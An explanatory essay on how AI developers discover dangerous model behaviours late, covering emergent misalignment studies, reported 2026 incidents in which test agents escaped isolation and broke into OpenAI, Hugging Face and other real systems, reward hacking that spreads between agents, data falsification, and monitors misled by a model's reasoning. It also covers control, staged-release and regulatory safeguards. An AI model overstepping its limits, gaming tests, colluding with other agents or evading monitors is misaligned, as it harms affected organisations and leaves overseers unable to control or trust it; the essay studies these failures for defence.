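In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, which is called emergent misalignment. ("Emergent" here means a broad change caused by narrow training, whatever the size of the model.) A developer checking the retrained model would naturally have tested its code, but Betley and colleagues saw the wider change because they asked about other subjects, such as what the model would do if it ruled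 the world.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice, which matters because a company is more likely to train on subtle errors by accident.

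*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original experiment. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared. The model apparently learned from the intent behind the answers as well as the code.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters that a model learns to imitate from its training text, some of whom are villains. In their account, further training that makes a villainous character more active also makes the model more likely to produce insecure code and everything else such a character would say. The researchers split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the harmful training. The feature with the strongest effect responded to the speech of morally dubious characters.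 Turning it up made the original model give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the retrained models.

Later experiments mostly support this account. In the 2026 work on persona subspaces, blocking a small set of internal directions throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to stories about villains and domination in the text that models first learn from. Further training on those human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Screening training data for unpleasant text would therefore have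 been a poor way for a developer to detect the danger.

After Wang and colleagues identified the feature, they could use it as a warning of misalignment. It was more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, but their behaviour test showed no misalignment until the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. That model scored zero for misalignment on the same behaviour test, but other tests showed more deception and sabotage of oversight.

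However, Wang and colleagues had found the feature by starting from a misbehaviour they already knew about. When they repeated the first part of the search without using it, the important features were still among the 100 that had increased most, but somebody would have had to interpret all 100. They leave open whether such a search could uncover a behaviour that nobody had seen.

A model that scores low on a test for misalignment may still be misaligned. In one set of experiments, about 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, as far as the test could show. But according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that later training on harmless examples can hide emergent misalignment from general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful training data.

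### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows fairly clearly what the company had and had not foreseen.

OpenAI knew about reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way that the task's author did not intend. It had isolated the test environment, checked the isolation, and monitored models' reasoning during many of its training runs. But it had not expected agents with separate tasks to find ways of communicating, divide up the work and adopt one another's goals. One agent paused because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

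Some staff had seen signs of this in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, when a team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these signs were. The reasoning monitors were also not running on the tests in question. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight.

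On 30 July Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it to them. OpenAI has reported that a faulty set-up at Irregular also let its models reach the internet.

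Although Anthropic had the full record of the incidents, it at first attributed them mainly to the set-up, because the models had often described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. It took the company weeks of further work to conclude that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers edited the record of the worst incident to make this evidence clearer, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

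Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier models. But it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits, and it had not closely tracked biased reasoning during training. This gap affected which model it released. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without them behaved slightly worse in tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. On a later test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version with more of the omitted kind of training averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

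Both companies could fairly claim to have named cheating and recklessness beforehand, but they had not tested for the circumstances that brought out this behaviour. Good ability testing had helped to create those circumstances, because it involved very hard tasks and long runs with safeguards off. The test included 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident, and 93 per cent of the problems that the agents discussed with one another were among these 198. OpenAI had set the problems to find out what its models could do, and it also learned how they behaved when they were stuck.

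### Cheating that spreads between agents

OpenAI's investigation suggested that the agents had influenced one another, but a single incident can't show how much that influence mattered. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effect directly in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents.

In each experiment, agents received programming problems with tests for their code. One test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent broke the rule.

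Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted and whether it was accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat.

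Catching the cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so the record marked nearly all of them as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents who had seen one cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

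A third of the team agents had cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out. A safety team would be unlikely to list such a sentence as a hazard.

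Vaid built networks of 256 agents to see how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. After three rounds, 12 per cent of agents were cheating if honest agents had posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30 per cent if they had not.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the figures don't measure how often such outbreaks happen in real use. But the experiments show that a measurement that is correct for one agent alone can be badly wrong for the same model in a team. Researchers had mostly tested reward hacking one agent at a time. A safety case that cited the 7 per cent figure for Luna would have had to cover only agents that never read each other's work.

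### Turning the last surprise into a test

Once people have seen a behaviour, they can write a test for it. OpenAI did this earlier in 2026 with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model behaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured, such as getting round restrictions to publish results that it had been told to post only internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access, built tests from these failures and then restored limited access. It reports, without giving figures, that improving the model on those tests also made it safer in use. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day that its investigators connected the activity on its systems with the break-in at Hugging Face.

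After that incident, OpenAI built another test from the hardest problems in the hacking test involved, adding a tempting but forbidden target in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the forbidden target in 56 per cent of runs. Astra, the model that OpenAI had just rated Critical for hacking, did not go after it in any run.

How far this result generalises depends on why Astra improved. If OpenAI had trained it on copies of the incident, it might have learned only to avoid that trap. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to reproduce the incident or target the test, though its training penalises cheating in general. The zero is therefore some evidence of a broader change. But OpenAI warned that the test covers two planted targets in unusually hard exercises, and doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

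AISI's results support the warning. AISI wrote a test based on different incidents, in which models had attacked real open-source software projects, and simulated all the outside systems. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

Anthropic's test results are similarly inconsistent. In its replica of OpenAI's incident, none of its released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, not even Mythos 5, which had broken into a real company's systems. The replica could detect the behaviour, because a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs.

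| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: forbidden target beside very hard hacking problems | GPT-5.6 Sol, 56% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |
| AISI: attacks outside the exercise, internet access not mentioned | – | GPT-6 Astra, 12% |
| Anthropic: replica of the Hugging Face incident | Claude Mythos 5, 0% | Claude Mythos 5.1, 0% |
| Anthropic: hacking exercise with no solution inside its limits | Claude Mythos 5, 82% | Claude Mythos 5.1, 33% |
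| Anthropic: attempts to leave a restricted environment in other coding work | Claude Mythos 5, 59% | Claude Mythos 5.1, 0% |

If Anthropic had tested only for a repeat of its rival's accident, Mythos 5 would have passed. These tests also all concern a model that oversteps its limits to finish a technical task, and the next unexpected behaviour need not resemble that.

Test results are harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested, and the suspicion can bias results in either direction. Apollo Research found that Astra voiced such suspicions in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at another, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Suspicion seemed to have the opposite effect in Anthropic's hacking exercise, where models did severe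 harm only when they had stated that at least part of the situation was fake. They might therefore do less harm where everything was plainly real, but this is only weakly reassuring because Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation.

A less specific test can catch more behaviours. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor look for anything that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's at this level or above. Nobody had to specify the behaviour beforehand, although the tasks came from past use and the monitor sorted its findings into known types, which OpenAI had recently increased from 6 to 11.

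### What a clean record allows

A developer may want to use a long run of good behaviour to set an upper limit on how often the model will misbehave. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials, the chance of not seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance equals 0.05 when pn ≈ 3, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without the behaviour, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n.

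| Trials with no events | Highest rate still compatible | Events this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The third row is the size of OpenAI's replay, in which the monitor found no cases in its most serious category, misbehaviour that is part of a wider harmful plan. That is a good result, but it is still consistent with 55 such cases a day in a product used a million times daily.

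Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, even a test of 1,000 runs would have had an 18 per cent chance of finding no falsified data.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. In Vaid's networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second programming problem. If the agents are treated as independent trials, the upper limit on the rate of cheating would be about 0.1 per cent. But on the first problem, cheating had reached 30 per cent in the networks without warnings. More trials on the second problem would have lowered the limit without revealing anything about the first.

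### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a clean record by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. A prompt that produces a refusal nearly every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and some prompts are much more dangerous than others. Their method uses the most dangerous prompts in a small test to estimate how dangerous the worst one will be among many more:

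1. Choose a behaviour and collect prompts that might bring it out.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability p that the model will respond with that behaviour. Testers can calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to particular words, or sample many answers.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest p, and plot −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the share of prompts that are at least as dangerous.
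4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The tenfold increase in prompts has then reduced −log p by a quarter. If each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a quarter, the worst of 100,000 prompts will work about 2 per cent of the time.

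Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72 per cent across all test sizes. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much less accurate. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts did so 72 per cent of the time.

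They also tried the forecasting method on propensities, using multiple-choice questions that let the model choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. They varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant for different kinds of work, and forecast the highest probability of a harmful choice. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on the questions where a forecast is most useful, which are those where no instructions in the small test had made the harmful choice the more likely one.

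A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten can be acceptable for planning safeguards if the alternative is to assume that a test that finds no failures means there is no risk. But the experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold, while popular models handle billions of requests. The prompts used to make the forecasts also came from the same source as those used to check them. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and customers find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate the forecasts remain after such changes.

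Like the 3/n rule, their method depends on somebody writing a yes-or-no question about whether the behaviour occurred in each response. A developer could have run 3 million programming tests on the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, and measured its rate of insecure answers very precisely, without finding out what it would say about ruling the world. More programming tests would not have revealed this, and the same is true of any ability that nobody tests for.

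A broader question, such as whether the model did anything reckless, covers more behaviours but is harder to answer reliably. When Anthropic ran one of its general monitors on the record of the worst Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation had misled the monitor, which flagged about half of the actions once the model's reasoning was removed from the record.

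## Safety arguments that do not depend on predicting the moment

A developer that cannot predict when a dangerous ability will appear can still argue about what will happen if it does. It can treat the model as though it already has the ability, limit what a model with that ability could do, or show that the developer would detect the ability in time to prevent lasting harm. These arguments rest on different premises, and some work much better than others for abilities that nobody has named.

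### Treating a threshold as crossed

In biology and hacking, OpenAI and Anthropic installed safeguards once they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Developers can use this approach to argue that a model is safe without anyone knowing when it crossed the threshold. The argument holds only if they have set their thresholds in the right places, their safeguards work, and they install them whenever the evidence leaves enough doubt.

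"Enough doubt" has to be a number, because no test lowers the chance of an ability to zero. If safeguards cost C and would prevent all of the expected harm L from a model with the ability, they are worth installing when the chance that the model has the ability is above C/L. In the earlier example, a test that catches the ability nine times out of ten lowered this chance from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent. That is low enough for the developer to do without the safeguards if the harm is 20 times their cost, which makes the cutoff 5 per cent, but not if the harm is 100 times their cost, which makes it 1 per cent.

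The drawback of this approach is false alarms. A company might reasonably accept the rule for output filters, which impose little burden, but resist it for pauses in training.

Critics can also object that a company has a reason not to run a test if a doubtful result would force it to act. Whether it does depends on the starting assumption. A safety case presumes that the system is unsafe, so a company that skips the test stays at 20 per cent and has to pay to install the safeguards. It would gain more by running a weak test and presenting it as a strong one, or by redefining the threshold. Outside reviewers can check for both if they can see the tests and the old definitions.

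Putting the burden on developers may also affect how their staff think, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

A developer can treat a threshold as crossed only if someone has defined it. Presuming that the whole system is unsafe also covers abilities nobody has named, but to overcome that presumption the developer would have to show that its list of dangers is complete.

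### Safeguards that assume the ability

A control argument avoids part of this problem by assuming from the start that the AI has the ability. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues worked through an example in which RobotCorp, an imaginary robotics company, wants an AI agent to write its code. RobotCorp could not rely on Google DeepMind's scheming argument for Gemini 2.5, because DeepMind had assumed its own oversight, which customers don't get with the model. RobotCorp's limit on harm, $10 million or a single death, was also far below the reviewers' limit of $1 billion.

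RobotCorp's target was a chance below 1 in 10,000 that the agent would cause such harm over three months, of which scheming could account for 1 in 40,000. Its team dropped the assumption that oversight designed for people would work on the agent. They assumed instead that the agent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread an act of sabotage over many small changes. The planned defences include:

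- automated checks that run where the agent cannot alter them;
- analysis of all the agent's changes together, to catch sabotage that no single change reveals;
- review by two people who do not see the agent's own explanation at first;
- physical limits on the robots that no software can override.

If RobotCorp later discovers that the agent is very good at sabotage, its safety argument still holds, because RobotCorp had already assumed this. The physical limits are especially useful against surprises, because a cap on the force of a robot's arm works the same way whether the dangerous code came from scheming, a mistake or something nobody had thought of.

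Even so, the team assumed that the agent cannot write to the systems that check its code. That is a substantial assumption after the break-outs of 2026, but it is narrower than claiming that the agent cannot cause harm, and testers can test it directly by trying to break it.

The defences also have to fail for different reasons. Suppose the code checks miss one sabotage attempt in 200, and the physical limits fail to contain one in 200. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 40,000 succeeds. But if the physical limits fail to contain one in ten of the attempts that the code checks miss, one in 2,000 succeeds. A new ability could link the failures of defences that were independent with earlier models.

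Barrett and colleagues had no measurements for RobotCorp's controls and listed the evidence for them as still to be gathered. They concluded that the example could support investing in the controls, but not yet deploying the agent.

### Safety cases that expire

Some researchers propose dynamic safety cases, which developers update as evidence arrives. Such a case has an expiry date and lists conditions that would end it sooner. Its premises are that the argument is sound today, that the developer will notice when a condition is met, and that something safe happens when the case lapses.

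RobotCorp's claim lasts three months and applies to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the company has to repeat its tests. Until the agent passes, it may suggest code but not add it to the product. Barrett and colleagues point out that the safety standards ISO 26262 and UL 4600 impose a similar duty when a company modifies a system.

The EU has a comparable rule in its Code of Practice, which AI companies can follow voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a company that follows the code must justify releasing a model and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would fail. The company must update its report if one of those conditions arises, or if something else seriously undermines the justification,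 such as better testing methods or a near miss with a similar model. A late discovery at one company can therefore lead its competitors to reopen their safety cases.

A model can become more capable without meeting any of the listed conditions for new tests. The team member who played RobotCorp's decision-maker noticed that the agent might improve just by building up notes and becoming familiar with the code and its reviewers. An expiry date limits this problem, but a new ability that only the scheduled tests can reveal will go unnoticed for six weeks on average if it is equally likely to appear at any time in the three months.

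How much protection an expiry date gives depends on what happens by default when it passes. RobotCorp's agent loses a permission until it passes the tests. Under the EU code, a company that deliberately changes a model has to finish a new assessment before releasing the change. After a relevant discovery about a model already on sale, the company should update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". It has to restrict or withdraw the model if it finds the risk unacceptable, but customers may keep using the model while the company decides.

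### Staged release

A company can also release a model to a few users, watch what happens, and widen access gradually. The argument is that any early harm will be small and visible, and that the company can stop in time.

How much harm happens first depends on the monitoring. Suppose that harmful events occur independently with probability p per use, that the monitor catches each with probability q, that people use the model r times a day, and that the company takes R days to respond. The expected number of harmful events before the response takes effect is

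1/q + p × r × R

The first term is the expected number of events up to and including the first one that the monitor catches. The second is the expected number while the company responds. Suppose an event occurs once in 100,000 uses, the monitor catches half of these events, and the response takes three days. With 10,000 uses a day, the company notices after about 20 days, and the expected total is 2.3 events. With a million uses a day, it notices within about five hours, but the expected total is 32.

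A smaller release reduces the damage done during the response but not the damage done before anyone notices, which depends only on q, the chance that the monitor catches a given event. If the monitor catches one event in a hundred, about a hundred will happen before it catches one, however slowly the company widens access. That may be tolerable when the events are bad advice, but when a single event could be a catastrophe, staging the release only delays it.

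The calculation also assumes that early users resemble later ones. Companies usually begin with users they have vetted, who are the least likely to attempt an attack, and an attacker can wait for the general release. A trial without incidents is therefore poor evidence about misuse, though it is good evidence about accidents and unexpected habits.

Monitoring for unnamed problems is also difficult because nobody knows what to record. The EU code notes that information leading up to an incident is often scattered, and that companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they learn of the incident. It asks companies to keep records beforehand. Without them, an investigator who later recognises a behaviour can't check how long it has been going on.

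The code also asks companies to give independent testers free access to their released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. More people searching in different ways should find problems sooner. However, companies may delay publication of the results for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, so other developers may hear about a problem late.

### Noticing and responding in time

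Staged releases and expiring safety cases both permit a model to have a dangerous property for a while. They work only if the developer can catch up. Start a clock when the property first becomes usable, whether by a person or by the model itself. Let N be the time until the developer notices, R the time from noticing until the response takes effect, and H the time until that response could no longer prevent irreversible harm. The developer is in time if

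N + R < H

A safety buffer has to cover similar delays, but it starts at an alert, before the dangerous ability exists. Here the ability already exists, so the developer doesn't need to know how fast its models are improving.

It isn't enough for the condition to hold on average. Suppose N + R averages 5 days and H is 10 days. If the total delay follows an exponential distribution, as waiting times for random events often do, the developer will be too late about 14 per cent of the time.

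Noticing a signal includes recognising what it means. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, N was much longer than the time it took somebody at OpenAI to see the first evidence.

RobotCorp's team raised the same problem with its own plan to shut down the agent if it was caught scheming, because harmful code might reach a robot before the shutdown. Its main answer was to make the agent wait while each change is checked, before the change enters the product. The shutdown would not fix code in robots already sold, so the company would also need an audit and perhaps a recall.

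#### Misuse after release

When a model runs on the company's own servers, R can be very short, because the company can block an account or switch off a feature. H is harder to judge. It is long only if the user has to keep coming back for help, because blocking the account only prevents further help. A biological weapon might take months to make, but if the model has already given the user everything they need, the company can no longer intervene, although the police still can.

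Hacking leaves less time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardest simulated network took just over five hours, so a monitor that reported the next morning would be too late to stop a similar attack. The company would need to detect and stop the attack as it happened, which makes this more an argument about safeguards than about late discovery.

The condition is easiest to meet when harm builds up slowly across many users. The friendlier models that gave worse medical advice are an example, because a company that found the effect after a month could correct it before most of the possible harm occurred.

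Barnett and Thiergart also think a developer can recognise an ability late and still guard against its misuse. Even if the ability appears suddenly, thorough tests of the finished model could find it before any outside user has access, and the developer could then add safeguards or cancel the release. They add that this depends on nobody leaking or stealing the model.

#### Theft

Once a thief has copied the weights, the developer can't withdraw the copy or add safeguards to it, so R is infinite. Discovering a new ability afterwards may still help governments prepare. Barnett and Thiergart cite a view that thieves may already have taken the weights of frontier models. A company that publishes its weights deliberately puts itself in the same position.

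Security therefore has to match what the model may turn out to be able to do, as well as what tests have found. The EU code partly achieves this by having companies consider the "current and expected capabilities" of their models when deciding which thieves to defend against. But it exempts any model that is less capable than one anyone can download. If testers have missed an ability, a company could wrongly claim that exemption, and the weights might be stolen before anyone found the mistake.

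#### Training and internal use

Barnett and Thiergart are most pessimistic about a model that acts against its developer. They argue that testing the finished model "may be insufficient" because the model could cause a loss of control while the developer is still training it or using it internally. Their example is a model that gets past internal security and copies itself to a server that nobody monitors. The developer would then be in the same position as if someone had stolen the model.

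The events of 2026 give this argument some support, but they also show that internal harm does not necessarily happen too fast for a response. OpenAI's models broke out during a test, but the company expects its later monitors to give an extra day or more of warning, which might have been enough time to stop them. The lesson for N is to monitor training and tests as they happen, without waiting for a scheduled evaluation.

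The model can affect N and R itself. Bad advice to a customer doesn't weaken the company's monitoring, but a model that learns to evade monitoring lengthens N, and one that can interfere with a shutdown lengthens R. A developer that measured both delays carefully on its previous model may still be wrong about the new one, because an ability nobody predicted has changed them. For internal use, the condition holds only if the developer can show that the model can't defeat the monitoring or the shutdown. This requires another inability argument, which has to be in place before training produces the ability.

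### What the people in charge understand

If researchers understood a network's internal workings well enough, they might be able to rule out an ability without waiting for a test to find it. The argument would need a reliable account of how the network produces its behaviour and evidence that the account omits nothing important. Nobody can yet provide that for a frontier model. Wang and colleagues found the internal feature behind emergent misalignment only because they already knew about the misbehaviour.

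Barrett and colleagues propose assessing the understanding of the person who approves the model. They worry that companies now make approval decisions under time pressure and with documents that AI systems helped to write, so a tidy safety case may no longer show that anyone understands it.

Under this proposal, the decision-maker has to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why the company is choosing between these options and not others. For each, the decision-maker should be able to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. In one proposed test, an expert plants an error in the safety case for the decision-maker to find. In another, the expert changes an assumption and the decision-maker writes down what would change as a result before seeing the answer. Decision-makers also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision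 depends on it.

A team of four tried the method on RobotCorp for 12 weeks, with members playing the roles of expert and decision-maker. They designed the tests but did not run them, so there is no evidence yet that passing a test leads to better decisions.

When the team compared their safety case with British government guidance on employees who turn against their employers, they found dangers they had missed. They had not considered whether the agent might manipulate staff or help a malicious person get into the company's systems. They found these dangers without waiting for an accident, but experts in another field had already described them, and a comparison of this kind can't reveal a danger that is new to everyone.

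A person can fully understand a safety case that leaves out the one danger that matters. Barrett and colleagues partly anticipate this criticism. They treat a decision-maker's unease as a reason to search for further defeaters, and they suggest that it may be useful just to recognise that nobody understands a system, presumably because this can justify holding back. One participant became wary because the argument seemed so complete, and said that a good argument can produce "the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives".

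The proposal is more likely to speed up the response than to give earlier warning, because a manager who already knows which conclusions depend on which assumptions can act quickly when an assumption fails.

### Starting from a list of hazards

Older safety-critical industries also learned much of what they know from accidents, but their engineers usually start by listing the hazards. They remove those they can and make the rest less likely or less severe. They log the hazards that remain, and a named person accepts the remaining risk or pays for more work. British regulators ask companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

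In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues criticised AI researchers for borrowing the safety case without most of this method. They argue that researchers justify AI safety cases by pointing to their use in dangerous industries, and that this justification fails unless researchers also adopt those industries' techniques. For example, they found a published AI case that cited test results as direct support for a claim without explaining why the results were enough. They also object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because a decision at one stage can create a danger that appears at another.

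Some safety cases cover only harm that involves thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI researchers define hazards, asking whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. Their criticism is especially relevant to late discoveries, because a company that also logs small harms has a better chance of recognising a pattern before it leads to serious harm.

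Their alternative works better for known hazards than for unknown ones. It starts with two dangers, models that help with weapons of mass destruction and models that deceive their developers, and traces the defences against them through development, release and later use. For weapons, they reason that the training data is too large to remove all the relevant knowledge, so the developer should train the model to refuse and then add further safeguards for the remaining risk. None of these steps would have identified emergent misalignment as a danger before Betley and colleagues found it.

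The standard of reasonable practicability also fits the worst AI risks badly. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of human extinction would seem to be infinite, and suggest that the standard eases the problem. It is hard to see how it could, because if the harm is infinite, no precaution that lowers its probability would be grossly disproportionate, and a developer would never be allowed to stop adding precautions.

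Buhl and colleagues, writing two years before this critique, answer part of it. They suggest safety cases for decisions about training and note that some industries prepare a safety case before building a system and update it throughout the system's life. They also think a safety case must show that the model is safe as well as that the process was careful, because a developer can follow every recommended step and still produce a model that can do something dangerous. They concede that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry.

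Tests of the finished model and records from its development complement each other when abilities are recognised late. Tests can reveal abilities that nobody designed, and reviewers can use the records to decide where to look, for instance if they show that a company trained the model heavily on hacking.

Safety engineers also have ways to extend their lists. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a system part by part using prompts such as "more", "late" or "other than", and asks what would happen if the part behaved that way. Barrett and colleagues suggest doing the same to every claim in a safety case. "Other than" is a useful prompt for a model that may have abilities outside its intended job, although the team still has to imagine what those might be.

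### What the rules require

The EU code deals with unforeseen abilities more directly than most company policies. Signatories must run open-ended tests to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". They run lighter tests at set points during a model's life and a full assessment before release. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin to allow for abilities that testers failed to draw out, improvements after the assessment, and users getting round safeguards. They must also estimate when their models will pass the next risk level.

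The code only partly reverses the burden of proof. A company may go ahead only after determining that the risks are acceptable, and it has to justify that conclusion in detail. But each company decides for itself which risks apply to its model, beyond a fixed list that every signatory must consider. Under the code's precautionary principle, companies should take current trends into account when they identify risks, which helps little with an ability that breaks the trend.

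In a statement published with the chapter, the independent experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI and working out what they meant for the office. They asked for a foresight unit and a way to update the code in emergencies. Companies also have longer to make older models comply. The deadline for models released before August 2025 is August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

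The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities:

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

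These deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so they put no limit on N. The reports also come after harm has happened, though they can still prevent a repeat elsewhere. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes a survey in which between 70 and 91 per cent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would effectively reduce the risk. The survey did not measure whether these practices work.

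California relies more on disclosure. The California Legislature's *SB 53* took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and protects whistleblowers, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An ability that nobody could have foreseen seems to fall outside this definition until somebody discovers it.

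The rules on incidents go somewhat further. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, even if nobody is hurt. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

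SB 53 also covers the period before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries can't include dangers that the assessments missed, but members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so the state may learn of problems the developer hasn't noticed.
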